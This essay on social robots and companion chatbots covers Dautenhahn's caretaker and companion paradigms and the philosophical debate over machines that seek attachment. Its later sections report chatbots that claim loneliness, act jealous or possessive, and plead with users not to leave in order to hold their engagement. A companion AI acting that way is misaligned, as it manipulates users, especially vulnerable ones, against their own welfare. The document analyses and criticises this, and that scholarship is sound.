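# Caretaker and companion models of social robots, and whether companion AI should be designed for usefulness rather than attachment

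## Dautenhahn's two models of how people and robots relate

Social robots are machines that deal with people partly through social means, such as speech, gaze, facial expression, gesture, or keeping a polite distance. In *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots*, Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn (2002) defined them loosely as robots for which social interaction with humans is important. The definition covers machines as different as toys, therapy aids and household helpers. Their designers have to decide what kind of relationship a person and a robot should have, and the makers of chatbots that people use for friendship or comfort now face the same question. They can design for a strong bond or for the good the machine does in the user's life, and a design that serves one aim may serve the other badly.

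Kerstin Dautenhahn, then professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Hertfordshire, posed the question early and fairly clearly in *Socially intelligent robots* (2007), an article in *Philosophical Transactions B*. She discussed research on household robots with good manners and on robots as educational or therapeutic toys for children with autism. She closed by examining different paradigms for the "social relationships" (her quotation marks) between robots and the people who interact with them.

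In Dautenhahn's caretaker paradigm, the robot shows social and emotional needs, and the human's role is to meet them. In her assistant or companion paradigm, the robot's role is to meet the human's needs by doing useful things in a socially acceptable way.

Both names are easy to misread. The caretaker is the human who looks after the robot, but readers who know of "care robots" for old people are likely to picture the reverse. Dautenhahn uses "companion" to mean a helpful, well-mannered robot, whereas today's "companion apps" mainly offer a relationship. Reading the modern meaning into her 2007 work almost reverses the contrast between the two models.

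### The person as caretaker

The standard example is Kismet, a robotic head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. It had large eyes and movable ears and lips, and it babbled instead of speaking. Its software contained "drives", numerical variables that represented needs such as social contact and stimulation. A variable drifted out of its set range when people ignored the robot or crowded it, and the robot's expression changed to match. People tended to move closer when it looked sad and back off when it looked distressed, which brought the variable back into range. They were therefore part of the robot's control loop, and mostly played that part without instructions.

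In *Roles and functions of robots in human society* (2003), Dautenhahn wrote that Kismet puts people in the role of caretaker to an "infant" robot, and that many responded as supportively and emotionally as they would to a human infant. She thought such exchanges could be a step towards a relationship, but that Kismet could go no further because it did not learn, remember or adapt to particular users.

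The toy company Bandai sold a much cruder version of the arrangement from 1996: the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy with a small screen and a few buttons. It beeped when its virtual creature needed feeding, cleaning or play, and the creature died if the owner ignored it for too long. The toy had no other function. A design of this kind succeeds if the person keeps responding.

Paro, a furry robotic seal from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, is harder to classify. According to *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, its designers made it look like a baby seal so that people would respond as they do to a puppy or another cute animal in need of care. Paro reacts to sound and touch as a pet would. Richardson (2007) pointed out in *My friend the robot*, an article for Times Higher Education, that it cannot do chores or help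 anyone to walk. Its makers describe it as a "mental commitment robot". Paro's manner places it with Kismet, but its makers intend it to improve the well-being of older people, especially those with dementia, and researchers have tested it in care homes on that basis. Because Paro's apparent need is meant to help the user, whether a machine casts a person as caretaker should be considered separately from whether it benefits that person.

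### The robot as a helper with manners

Dautenhahn's colleagues at Hertfordshire worked on the companion model from 2004, through the European Union projects Cogniron, LIREC and ACCOMPANY. *In Good Company?*, a paper from the group, describes how a companion robot could remind an older person living at home to drink and take medicine, keep them company, and alert care staff after a fall. The group also ran a "Robot House", an ordinary home for testing early versions of these robots over longer periods.

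The paper cites Dautenhahn's 2007 article for its definition of a companion robot. Robohub's *Robot companions are coming into our homes* (2016) gives a short version, a robot "capable of providing useful assistance in a socially acceptable manner", and adds that the robot's first goal is to assist humans. Under this definition, a companion robot must be both useful and socially acceptable. A robot that delivers the right tablets on time but startles an old man by rolling up behind his chair doesn't meet the social requirement, and a charming robot that can't deliver anything isn't useful.

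For the second half Dautenhahn used the word "robotiquette", meaning social rules for robot behaviour that people find comfortable and acceptable. *What Is Human–Robot Interaction?*, a textbook chapter, explains that a robot lacks rules that are obvious to people, such as answering "thank you" with "you're welcome" or approaching someone safely and politely, until a designer attends to them. Dautenhahn told Richardson that she used humanoid features such as faces mainly as an interface, because people like to know where to speak and look when they talk to a machine.

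In her 2003 paper, Dautenhahn distinguished a robot's social skills from a user's attachment to it. Her table of robot applications ranges from the Mars Rover, which needs no social skills, to nursing and therapy robots, which she thought could not work without social skills and human acceptance. Hospital transport robots fall in between because they need few social skills, though some might help people accept them. In the table, she mentioned attachment only for pet robots such as Sony's robotic dog Aibo, calling it crucial to their market success. She noted the importance of safety and ethical issues only for nursing and therapy robots. She therefore treated attachment as a commercial requirement for entertainment products and acceptance as the requirement for machines that look after people.

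### Vulnerable users and the word "relationship"

When Dautenhahn drew this contrast in 2007, she worried that vulnerable users might spend emotional resources on machines that seek their friendship. Emotional resources are the limited time, attention, care and trust that a person can give to relationships. A vulnerable user is someone whose age, isolation, illness or impairment makes harm from a one-sided bond more likely or more serious. In the preface to *Proceedings of the Symposium on Robot Companions*, Dautenhahn and te Boekhorst (2005) had already written that robots' interactions with children, elderly people and people with special needs raise sensitive ethical issues. They also thought it unclear whether home robots would become task machines, assistants, companions or friends, and noted that people often use technology in ways its designers never envisaged. At the same symposium,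 Dautenhahn, Ben Robins and Janek Dubowski presented a paper on children with autism, described in its title as a cautionary tale about whether robots act as "isolators or mediators".

The worry assumes that care is scarce, so that care given to a machine may be care that someone else would have received, and that the machine gains nothing from it. Even if both are true, the person giving the care is not necessarily worse off. A widow who strokes a robotic seal might otherwise have phoned her daughter, or she might have sat alone. Neither the work on robotiquette nor the work on autistic children's play was designed to test which is more common.

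Dautenhahn was consistent on the second premise for years. In 2003 she warned that she used "social relationship" and "attachment" to describe the user's side, not to credit robots with human-like social or emotional capacities. People have always grown attached to objects, she observed, and someone may become fond of a particular car or project a personality onto it. But the car never initiates anything, and the relationship exists only in the person's mind. In February 2007 she told Richardson that "we have to be careful how we use the term 'relationship'". She said she had a relationship with her car, but it was not the same as one with a human, and robots were not sentient creatures.

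Unlike a car, a robot can start an interaction by turning its head, calling out, or looking sad when someone leaves. Dautenhahn counted social robots among persuasive technologies, which are systems designed to change people's attitudes or behaviour, and she held that the ethical issues of persuasion apply to them as well. Kismet's sad face is a small example of such persuasion. It is harmless enough in a laboratory, but if a product uses such a face, someone has to decide what it is for.

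Dautenhahn's own therapy work shows that a robot can be useful without doing chores. The robot in the Aurora project, which she and her colleagues had run since 1998, had a role she called "primarily and fundamentally social". In a trial with 18 children with autism, most showed more interest in it than in a toy that did not react. She wanted the robot to hold a child's attention for as long as the therapy required, for example at least four to ten minutes, so that there was time to draw the child into interactions of therapeutic value, such as the planned turn-taking games. Engagement in that project was a means, and success was measured by what the child learned.

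### The dog as a model

Dautenhahn's earlier writing gave companion robots an emotional role, so the 2007 contrast is not simply one between emotional robots and practical ones. In *Robots We Like to Live With?!*, Dautenhahn (2004) proposed a personalised robot that could serve as a companion for life, and took the dog as her model. She noted that dogs cannot read, write or play chess. They do perform some tasks, as guards or as guides for the blind, but they also give company and emotional support, and many people find them ideal companions. She wrote that robot companions need to be socialised and personalised above all so that they can meet the "social, emotional and cognitive needs" of the people they live with.

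Much of the paper is about how to get there. A puppy has a critical period for social learning that closes at about 16 weeks. A livestock-guarding dog that spends those weeks among sheep will treat sheep as its primary social companions for the rest of its life. Dautenhahn suggested raising robots in a comparable way, in three phases:

1. Researchers study how people react to different robot behaviours and appearances, and which designs suit which setting.
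2. Trainers in the laboratory form a robot's basic "social personality", which produces different "breeds".
3. A household picks a breed, and the robot adjusts its default settings to that household through years of experience.

Dautenhahn included the second phase partly because she assumed that people would not want to put as much time and effort into socialising a robot as they put into a dog. She thought buyers might still like a robot they could shape, as many prefer a puppy to an old dog with settled habits, but most of the robot's upbringing happens before the sale. She modelled the robot on the dog's fit with the household and the support it gives, but left out much of the care a dog needs.

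That partly reconciles the two papers. The 2007 distinction depends on whose needs the design serves, and in the 2004 paper those needs, including emotional ones, are the human's. Any such machine can be described by who has the needs and what kind of needs they are. A pill reminder meets a practical need of the user, and a robot that calms a frightened patient meets an emotional one. Only machines that present needs of their own, such as Kismet and the Tamagotchi, put the person in the caretaker's position.

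Some of the tension remains, though. A real dog needs looking after, and owners may value it partly because it needs them. A designer who copies the dog closely will copy that need along with the support. Dautenhahn's closing lines in 2004 also fit poorly with her later remark about sentience. In them she imagined robots that would "voluntarily" try to get along with people and might ultimately even begin to like them. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because she was describing future machines in 2004 and present ones later, but in 2004 she clearly found friendship with robots more attractive than her 2007 worry suggests. She returned to the companion role in 2015, in the context of care homes.

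### From robots to chatbots

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot or agent for many kinds of tasks, though some users also come to treat it as a companion. Unlike Dautenhahn's robots, both speak fluently and have no body.

A chatbot has no body, so it cannot provide most of the services on the Hertfordshire list. It can remind someone to take a tablet but cannot bring it to them. *Digital Companionship* (2025) studied users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, and found that the absence of embodied experience fundamentally limited what the software could give them. One man with a deep emotional investment in his Replika described their regular walks in the park but still called that world "make-believe". Robotiquette for a chatbot involves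 no approach distance, so it concerns what the system says and when, such as how it responds to a goodbye or to the news that the user has made a new friend.

Fluent speech matters more. Kismet could look sad, but the person had to guess the rest, whereas a chatbot can say that it was lonely, that it is hurt, or that it would rather the user stayed. Displayed need is any words or behaviour that make a machine appear lonely, hurt, jealous or dependent on the user. It puts a person in the caretaker's position even when there is nothing to feed or stroke. Software can also keep a record of the user between conversations, which provides the memory of particular people that Dautenhahn found missing in Kismet. A participant in *Digital Companionship* asked, "What are my ethical obligations as a partner in the relationship?", which people probably wouldn't ask about a car.

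Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to another, uses them as a source of safety, and feels distress at separation. Emotional dependence is reliance on a machine for comfort or self-worth to the point where its absence distresses the user or it displaces other support. Both can involve distress at absence, but a person may be attached to something without it displacing other support. Designing a companion for usefulness means judging it by the good it does in the user's life rather than by the strength of the bond or the time spent with it. This allows for comfort and some attachment, as long as the user is better off for it.

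By these definitions, a companion chatbot can partly fit both paradigms. Its makers sell it to meet the user's needs, as an assistant does, but it may also display needs of its own, as Kismet does. The same program can calm someone and, minutes later, plead with them not to log off. The product's label does little to settle which paradigm applies, because the uses of companions and assistants overlap. *Digital Companionship* found that ChatGPT users also valued its humanlike conversation and its social and emotional functions, though they thought of it with more distance. Dautenhahn could classify whole machines because a robot head in a laboratory and a helper in a kitchen were different objects. For chatbots, her distinction has to apply to single behaviours, such as the reply to a goodbye.

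## Philosophical arguments for and against machines that seek friendship

Dautenhahn's worry about vulnerable users combines several claims, and many people accept some but reject others. The list below reconstructs the argument from her distinction and from other critics of social robots, none of whom stated it in exactly these steps.

1. People respond socially to slight cues, such as a face, a voice or a turn of the head.
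2. A machine that shows need draws care out of people.
3. A person's emotional resources are limited, so whatever goes to a machine is no longer available for anyone else.
4. The machine cannot return what it receives.
5. Vulnerable users are the least able to discount the show.
6. A machine can earn its place by being useful, without the bond.

The conclusion is that designers should build companions for usefulness and should not make them court attachment, least of all from vulnerable users.

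Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical, and studies could in principle refute any of them. Premise 4 describes what present machines are. Premise 6 is mixed, because trials can show whether a machine does good without a bond, but whether that good is enough is a moral judgement. The conclusion also needs a moral premise that people usually leave unstated, that it is wrong to elicit someone's care for a thing that cannot return it, at least when another design would serve that person as well. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about what makes this wrong. Some writers say it is a false belief, and others say it is exploitation, a counterfeit relationship or the loss of human company. Designers would have to address each of these differently.

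### Slight cues and shows of need

Few people dispute premise 1. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, point out that even a sock seems like a cute creature if someone moves it the right way. They also describe a study that compared how preschool children treated the robotic dog Aibo and a stuffed dog. About a quarter of the children said Aibo was alive and two-thirds said it had mental states, and the figures for the stuffed dog were similar. Yet they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and Aibo 39 times. What people say about a machine's nature can therefore be a poor guide to how they treat it, which weakens the case for relying on a clear label to protect users.

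Some evidence for premise 2 comes from a study of LOVOT, a small robot with flapping wings that approaches people as if it wants them to pick it up. *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults* reports interviews with five people who tried it, and they often treated it as they would a child. One called herself its "nenek", the Malay word for grandmother, and worried about dropping it. Another shut the bathroom door so that it wouldn't get wet, because she knew it was electronic. Five interviews cannot show how common this response is, but they do show that people can care for a robot without being confused about what it is.

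According to *Helpless machines and true loving care givers*, a feminist critique of robotics, roboticists often modelled the contact between people and robots on that between caregivers and infants, so that the robot could learn from the people around it. If a company keeps the robot in the infant's role after this research purpose has gone, the design needs another justification.

### Whether the machine deceives anyone

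Sony marketed Aibo partly on the relationship owners would have with it. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, quoted promotional material that described Aibo as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts" rather than a toy. The robot displayed six "emotions", and it "grew up" faster the more its owner played with it. This approach fits what Dautenhahn calls the caretaker paradigm.

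Robert Sparrow, a philosopher then at the University of Melbourne, objected to using robot pets to comfort lonely old people. He began with research suggesting that contact with real animals can lower blood pressure and make people happier. He argued that most of the benefits expected from robot pets, including the most important ones, depend on the owner mistaking the robot for a real animal, consciously or not, so an owner who benefits significantly must be deluded. Sparrow called this a morally deplorable kind of sentimentality and thought it violated a weak duty that people owe themselves to see the world accurately. He also thought manufacturers act unethically in so far as their designs presuppose or encourage the delusion.

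Apart from the charge of paternalism that such a duty invites, the argument depends on the empirical claim that owners benefit only if they are mistaken about what the robot is. Families who kept a retired social robot give some reason to doubt this. In *The robot that stayed*, twelve of nineteen families expressed affection or concern for the robot. A nine-year-old called Lucas described it as "kind of like my little brother", and added that he knew it was a robot but would feel sad if it was gone. Sparrow could answer that the mistake is unconscious, and the children who spared Aibo but mistreated the stuffed dog give that answer some support. But if nothing an owner says can count as evidence against the delusion, it is hard to say what could.

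Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, challenged the deception objection in 2010. According to Lancaster University's summary, he argued that a person's bond with a robot is much like a child's with a teddy bear, or an adult's with a cat or a treasured gadget. Few people think a teddy bear wrongs a child. In *Are friends electric?*, Prescott and Robillard (2020) add the example of theatre, where audiences suspend disbelief and nobody accuses the actors of fraud. They argue that people can see a robot as a designed machine and as something with intentions, and can switch between the two views or hold both at once.

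The comparisons with teddy bears and theatre both have limits. Sharkey and Sharkey, who don't object to robots as toys, distinguish a teddy bear, a puppet and a robot by who is in control. A child knowingly makes up the bear's opinions. Someone else works the puppet, but a child left alone with it soon finds that it does nothing. A robot keeps acting when nobody else is in the room. A companion chatbot is even less like a teddy bear, since it produces its own side of the conversation and stores the user's. A theatre audience has bought tickets for a pretence that ends at a known time, and these conditions are absent at home.

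Designers can partly shape how people think of a robot by showing them how it works. Prescott and Robillard describe an experiment in which children rated the robot Zeno as more "like a machine" when they saw the operator press a button on its chest than when the operator started the same behaviour remotely.

Sparrow's objection is too broad if it applies to everyone who enjoys a robot while knowing what it is. A narrower objection, to false claims about what machines feel, still holds against the replies and doesn't depend on a theory of sentimentality. Sony's claim that its robot had "real emotions" was false regardless of what the buyer felt, and so is a chatbot's statement that it spent the evening lonely.

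### Exploitation and the UK principles of robotics

A person can also hold accurate beliefs about a machine and still be harmed if someone else exploits their attachment to it. The fourth of five rules that a British group of fourteen, including Dautenhahn, drafted at a meeting of two national research councils in September 2010 mainly addresses this risk. The group put the rules online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). The group addressed the rules to the people who design, sell and use robots, reasoning that robots are tools and cannot be responsible for anything.

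Rule 4 has two versions. Under the semi-legal version, designers should not make robots "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Under the version for general readers, nobody should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit such users. According to the commentary, robot toys that give comfort and "even a form of companionship" to people who cannot keep a pet are welcome, but once a user becomes attached, the manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs or desires that unfairly cost the owner or the family more money. Companion chatbots now raise a similar risk.

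The group proposed guaranteeing users a way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, perhaps through a bar code on the robot or a public register of what each model does. They found this the hardest rule to phrase, understandably, since a robot can meet the demand for transparency and still sustain the illusion. Lucas, for instance, knew that his robot was a robot. A register entry might tell a daughter what her mother's robotic dog is for, but it would not make the dog's whimper less affecting. The plain version of the rule is better on this point because it covers how people use the illusion as well as whether the user has access to the facts.

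Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, asked whether rule 4 is correct as a statement about the nature of robots. Bryson (2017), by contrast, defended the rules in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, including the idea that nobody should deceive users about a robot's capacities or moral status. On either view, rule 4 is more permissive than the conclusion of the six premises, because it allows companionship and lets a robot give an impression of intelligence. Three years after her 2007 article, Dautenhahn endorsed this rule, which prohibits exploiting attachment but does not prohibit attachment itself.

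In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* (2009), the roboticist Matthias Scheutz argued that one-sided bonds are easy to exploit because human emotional responses evolved among creatures that shared them. A friend who thinks of cheating you will normally feel guilt or empathy, which gives you some protection, but a robot feels neither. Scheutz imagined a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses its owner's trust to sell things. In the British group's example, the manufacturer does much the same without needing to hack the robot.

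Scheutz's remedy was to give complex robots emotional mechanisms that might let them have feelings about themselves and others. This is strange from the standpoint of usefulness, because if it worked, the owner would be living with something that did have needs and would be a caretaker again, with better reason than before. He later took a more balanced view in *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which covers both the benefits of companionship and well-being and the dangers of one-sided bonds and subconscious influence. He and his co-authors recommended rethinking relationships with robots to keep the benefits of attachment and reduce the harm.

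### What the machine cannot give back

Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a different fear. She used the term "relational artifacts" for robots built specifically to encourage a relationship. As Dautenhahn and two colleagues later summarised her argument, such contact is not authentic, and people may come to prefer it because it is easy, predictable and non-judgemental. Unlike the owner in Sparrow's argument, who is mistaken about the robot, Turkle's owner may prefer it to his neighbours because he understands what it is, so telling him the truth would not help. Evidence can test her prediction about how people's preferences change, but the rest of her argument is a judgement about what a relationship ought to contain.

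The philosopher John Danaher disputes that judgement. As Prescott and Robillard recount, he starts from Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful, those who give pleasure, and "virtue" friends, who admire and wish each other well. Several writers grant that robots could be the first two kinds of friend but think the third is out of reach because it demands mutuality, authenticity, equality and a varied life together. Danaher replies that these are technical obstacles, not metaphysical ones. People judge their human friends by how they behave, he argues, since nobody can inspect a friend's inner life. A robot that behaved as a good friend does would therefore be one by the same standard. On that view, premise 4 is at most true for now.

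Years of kindness from a person are good evidence of goodwill because they take so much effort to fake. Kind sentences from a companion AI are much weaker evidence, since a company can produce them for a million users at once and may do so to keep people subscribed. Danaher could answer that friendship consists of the conduct itself, whatever lies behind it. Anyone who accepts that answer has little reason to keep premise 4, but those who reject it will want to know what the system was built to maximise.

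Prescott and Robillard think Aristotle's account of friendship is the wrong standard. People value caring for a frail parent and living with a dog, though neither is an equal relationship. They prefer the duties of friendship in Buddhist thought: generosity, kind speech, acting for the other's welfare, reciprocity, impartiality and honesty. They suggest that a designer could program much of this. They offer the list in defence of robot friendship, but a machine that followed it would look a lot like one designed for usefulness, because it would act for the user's welfare and be honest, so it would not pretend to miss the user.

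Their comparison with dogs is weaker. A dog benefits from its owner's care, for instance when it is fed, but a robot cannot benefit. Still, people tend graves and admire singers who will never hear of them, and few would say they are worse off for it. Prescott and Robillard even suggest that human concern for things that cannot return it may be something to celebrate. So premise 4 doesn't show harm unless people's care is also scarce.

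### Whether care runs out

Premise 3 treats time, attention, care and trust as a single limited resource, but they behave differently. Time is fixed, so an evening with a chatbot replaces some other activity, though that activity may be watching television rather than seeing other people. Attention is also limited at any given moment. Caring for one person does not necessarily leave less care for others. Parents who have a second child do not usually love the first one half as much, and people who look after others often get better at it. Trust can grow or shrink with experience of any kind.

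The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued that robots could usurp people's time and capacity for emotional investment. Prescott and Robillard, however, cite evidence that social robots can teach social skills, start conversations between people and bolster feelings of self-worth that might encourage someone to seek company. This evidence is thin. In a review they cite of 95 studies with older people, nine reported an effect on relationships. Three of those found more social interaction or stronger ties, two found less loneliness, and three found friendlier contact with peers. A separate review of randomised trials found no robust effects across studies. Nor has anyone established that robots drain people's time and emotional capacity. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research centre, was still calling for large, long-term studies of how people's bonds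 with social robots affect them, and of how widespread use affects relationships between humans.

Two of the LOVOT participants were still looking after grandchildren when they began to mother the robot. Nothing in their interviews suggests that the grandchildren received less care, though so small a study could hardly have detected it. What the machine displaces matters more, and that depends on the person and the design. A robotic seal that residents pass around in a lounge takes up time they are already spending together, while a chatbot that prompts its user to stay ten more minutes at midnight takes time from sleep or from a partner in the next room. Premise 3 is too strong as a general law of emotion, but it holds where a machine competes for hours that would have gone to people, and displaying need is an effective way to compete for them.

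The premise also misses a second kind of depletion, in which a companion robot may reduce the care its user receives from other people. Sharkey and Sharkey reproduce customer reviews of the Hello Kitty Robot, a talking toy that its marketers recommended to parents short of time. One mother wrote approvingly that her son "hardly even talks to me at all". The Sharkeys could not authenticate the reviews and do not treat them as rigorous evidence. But in the case this review describes, the mother's care for her child was at risk, even though the boy had never given the robot anything he owed to someone else.

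### Lost human contact and the care-home exception

Many critics of robots in elder care worry mainly that other people will withdraw their care. In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey list six concerns, starting with a possible reduction in human contact. Another is deception and infantilisation. Infantilisation means treating an adult like a child, and it doesn't depend on what the user believes about the robot. A retired judge may enjoy a robotic kitten, know exactly what it is, and still find that the staff have begun to talk to him like a small child.

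*In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that robots in service roles will most likely reduce human contact in aged care, because the sector is under economic pressure. This applies to useful robots as much as to those that seek affection, since a machine that mops the floor replaces a cleaner who might have stopped to chat. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow imagines this taken to an extreme in a home staffed only by robots, with window-sized televisions in place of windows. Most show spectacular parks, but a few residents have set theirs to show the real view outside.

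UnHerd's opinion piece *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) grants that a robotic dog may soothe someone with advanced dementia by giving them something to care for, but raises the concern that it also gives the family an excuse to stay away. Prescott and Robillard argue that anyone who predicts such an outcome should identify the causal chain that leads to it, and should remember that human carers sometimes mistreat old people too. The Sparrows do describe a causal chain, but whether it occurs depends on budgets and staffing rules that no robot designer controls.

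Dautenhahn, Campbell and Syrdal (2015), in *Does anyone want to talk to me?*, repeat the concerns of Turkle and the Sharkeys. They also admit that researchers in their own field are tempted to concentrate on companionship because it is easier, and ask whether they should. Robots that play games with people are feasible, whereas robots that handle objects and move safely around a frail person are much harder to build. As an initial look at the question, they interviewed three residents and three nurses in one care home, and also drew on Campbell's experience of working in care homes.

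Dautenhahn and her colleagues base their case for robots on how little conversation takes place in some care homes. Residents did not choose to live with each other and may not share a first language. One may have dementia, another a learning disability and a third terminal cancer. Staff are short of time, and some find it hard to enjoy a conversation that repeats itself every few minutes. Robots that took over physical tasks would free some staff time, but they would not make strangers like each other. The researchers conclude that where residents can expect very little human contact, and may suffer from it, a robot could make them less lonely, either directly or by helping residents and carers talk to one another. They do not want robots to replace people. They still call contact with a robot mechanical and inauthentic, and write that no robot of the day could match a person stroking someone's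 hair.

This limits the 2007 position more than it abandons it. The definition of a companion robot is unchanged from the earlier article, and the needs in question are the residents'. A robot that listens to a resident describe a sore knee asks for nothing. Premise 3 now matters less where nobody else is there to receive the care, and Premise 6 now covers company, because relieving loneliness counts as a use. The paper mentions Paro, the robotic seal, as a successful companion. Paro works by seeming to want affection, but Dautenhahn and her colleagues don't discuss whether a robot for lonely residents may behave as though it needed them.

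The exception also depends on human contact being scarce, and a robot can help make it scarce. If a care home buys robots because its residents see few people, and then cuts the post of activities organiser because it has robots, the purchase has created some of the loneliness that justifies it. Sparrow had already called it perverse to answer isolation with robot pets when society could multiply the opportunities for human contact. The 2015 argument is therefore strongest where the robot supplements existing human contact and someone checks that this contact doesn't fall. A care home can check this using its rotas and visitor books, but the maker of a companion chatbot mostly knows only what users type about their other relationships.

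### Usefulness when the bond does the work

If company is a use, the line between usefulness and attachment is harder to draw. Companions and assistants already overlap in use, and *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a paper on AI companions that act as agents, adds that both increasingly run on the same software. Companions differ from assistants in their relational purpose and the settings that serve it. But people even grow fond of cleaning robots, as Prescott and Robillard note, and of bomb-disposal robots that nobody designed to be likeable, so designing only for usefulness will not prevent bonds from forming.

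Sometimes the bond itself helps, or even the robot's show of need. The woman with advanced dementia who calms down when she has something to look after benefits from being needed. A strict reading of premise 6 would rule out her robotic dog and allow only something like a pill dispenser. The premise is more defensible as a claim about design aims. Usefulness can justify a machine, and a bond can be part of that usefulness, but the strength of the bond doesn't justify the machine on its own.

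Defenders of robot friendship come close to agreeing with its critics. Prescott and Robillard sort relationships with robots by ethical risk, using four dimensions from research on human relationships. The risk is lower when a relationship is cooperative, superficial and task-oriented and favours the human, as with a robot that helps customers in a shop. It is higher when the relationship is intense, emotional or competitive, or when it favours the robot. Dautenhahn's caretaker and companion paradigms fall near opposite ends of this scale. The two sides disagree about how much risk is worth taking for people who might otherwise have no one.

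### Who counts as vulnerable

*Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* (Kropf, 2025) suggests a better way to think about Premise 5 than listing groups such as children, the very old, people with dementia, and the isolated. On the usual individualist view, autonomous people reflect on their own wishes and act on them, so dementia steadily removes autonomy. On a relational view, other people help make up a person's autonomy from the start, and they can continue to support it. Kropf gives them three tasks: finding out what the person wants or would have wanted, acting to preserve it, and taking responsibility by being able to give reasons for what they did.

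Kropf thinks robots can help with the first two tasks in early dementia. A robot might detect that a man needs the toilet and tell a nurse, or go with him. It can answer the same question a hundred times without losing patience. The third task is more doubtful, since a robot can produce a sentence that looks like a justification without having weighed any reasons. Kropf adds that robots that require interaction make little sense in later stages.

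If autonomy depends on other people, so does vulnerability. Two women may have the same diagnosis and the same robotic dog, but only one has a daughter who visits on Sundays and remembers that her mother always hated dolls. Nobody visits the other woman, or would notice if the dog began to upset her. The 2015 argument is strongest in her case because she has so little human contact, but she also has the least protection if the robot does harm.

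Kropf trusts the machines more than the argument about exploitation warrants. He writes that robots do not pursue arbitrary goals of their own and can generally act more objectively than human carers, because they follow their programming. But the programming may serve somebody else's goals, which was the British group's concern about manufacturers. He also suggests that forgetfulness can be an advantage, since the robot may seem new and enriching each day. But forgetfulness also undermines disclosure, because if a nurse explains at breakfast that the seal is a machine, the resident may no longer know it by lunch. The right to "lift the curtain" then helps her only if a relative or staff member can exercise it on her behalf.

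Being unable to recognize that a robot's affection is simulated is not always harmful in itself. In advanced dementia, it may be why a robotic dog gives any comfort at all. It becomes dangerous when someone profits from it, or when the robot gives others a reason to stop visiting. People without any cognitive impairment can also be vulnerable. A man whose wife died last month may understand exactly what a chatbot is but have nobody else to talk to in the evenings. He may be more vulnerable than Lucas, who has family to notice if something goes wrong.

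## How displayed need can draw care and attachment from a user

A widower who talks to a chatbot in the evenings may want comfort, or he may miss having someone to look after. Psychologists attribute these wishes to separate motivational systems, and a machine can appeal to one without the other.

Attachment theory first explained the bond between infants and the adults who care for them, and researchers then extended it to bonds with adult partners, pets and objects. It holds that people under stress or in discomfort look for an attachment figure, someone they see as reliable or protective. The caregiving system is the set of motives that lead people to protect and comfort others who show signs of need. When a baby cries and its mother picks it up, the baby's attachment system and the mother's caregiving system are both active.

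Dautenhahn's caretaker paradigm works only if people respond to the robot's needs by caring for it. Her distinction between caretaker and companion robots also applies to chatbots if comfort and displayed need affect people differently, because a designer could then build a chatbot that offers comfort without displaying need.

### Why a chatbot can become an attachment figure

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a working paper from Harvard Business School, argues that people can become attached to AI companions and also feel moved to care for them. On attachment, he argues that people most need an attachment figure when distressed, and a companion chatbot is available at three in the morning, when a friend is asleep. Its replies pick up what the user has just said, so it seems to understand. It usually agrees that the user's feelings make sense,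 and it seems not to judge, so there is little risk in telling it something shameful. These qualities make the user more likely to turn to it when upset, and if it helps, they have a reason to do so again.

De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and other people on seven features. A favourite object is always available but can't respond. A celebrity seems to have an inner life but doesn't reply to the fan. A dog responds, doesn't judge and needs looking after, but it can't tell its owner that a grievance is justified. Friends can do that, but they aren't always free and they sometimes criticise. Only the AI companion has all seven features, so he calls it a "hyper attachment" object. The classification is his own, and it supports that name only if each feature strengthens attachment and the effects add up. Constant agreement might just as well lead users to value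 a chatbot's sympathy less, as they would praise from someone who praises everybody.

Usefulness may help users become attached to a robot. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, propose that people first expect an AI system to meet some need, then judge how interacting with it makes them feel, and finally form a stable mental picture of it. They cite long-term research in which people did not easily become attached to robots that had no practical use. This would help explain why people grow fond even of cleaning robots.

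Attachment theory also gives a reason not to treat a strong bond as the sign of a good product. People whose attachment figure supports them reliably tend to feel secure, while those who get inconsistent support may become anxious about the relationship and seek more closeness and reassurance. De Freitas suggests that abrupt updates could have this second effect on a chatbot's users. A company that looked only at how often users came back could mistake their anxiety for satisfaction.

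### How displayed need recruits care

Companion chatbots often talk as if they had problems and feelings of their own, and a chatbot can tell a particular user that it needs them. De Freitas argues that such appeals activate the user's caregiving system, so the user wants to comfort the chatbot when it appears distressed. If the distress is about the user leaving, the obvious way to comfort it is to stay. For a user who is also attached to the chatbot, closing the app means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning a figure that seems to need them. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture".

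He thinks companies have a motive to encourage it, because companion apps typically make money from engagement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes companions that behave like anxious or jealous partners, including some that users discussed in a Reddit thread called "Does your Replika get possessive of you?". It suggests that such behaviour could arise when developers optimise a system for engagement or try to make a character believable. Developers might therefore build a companion that displays need or makes users feel guilty without intending to.

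The chatbot De Freitas describes puts people in much the same position as Kismet did, though De Freitas does not cite Dautenhahn. People could bring Kismet's "drives" back into range, but a chatbot that pleads at every goodbye has no such range, so the user can never stay long enough to satisfy it.

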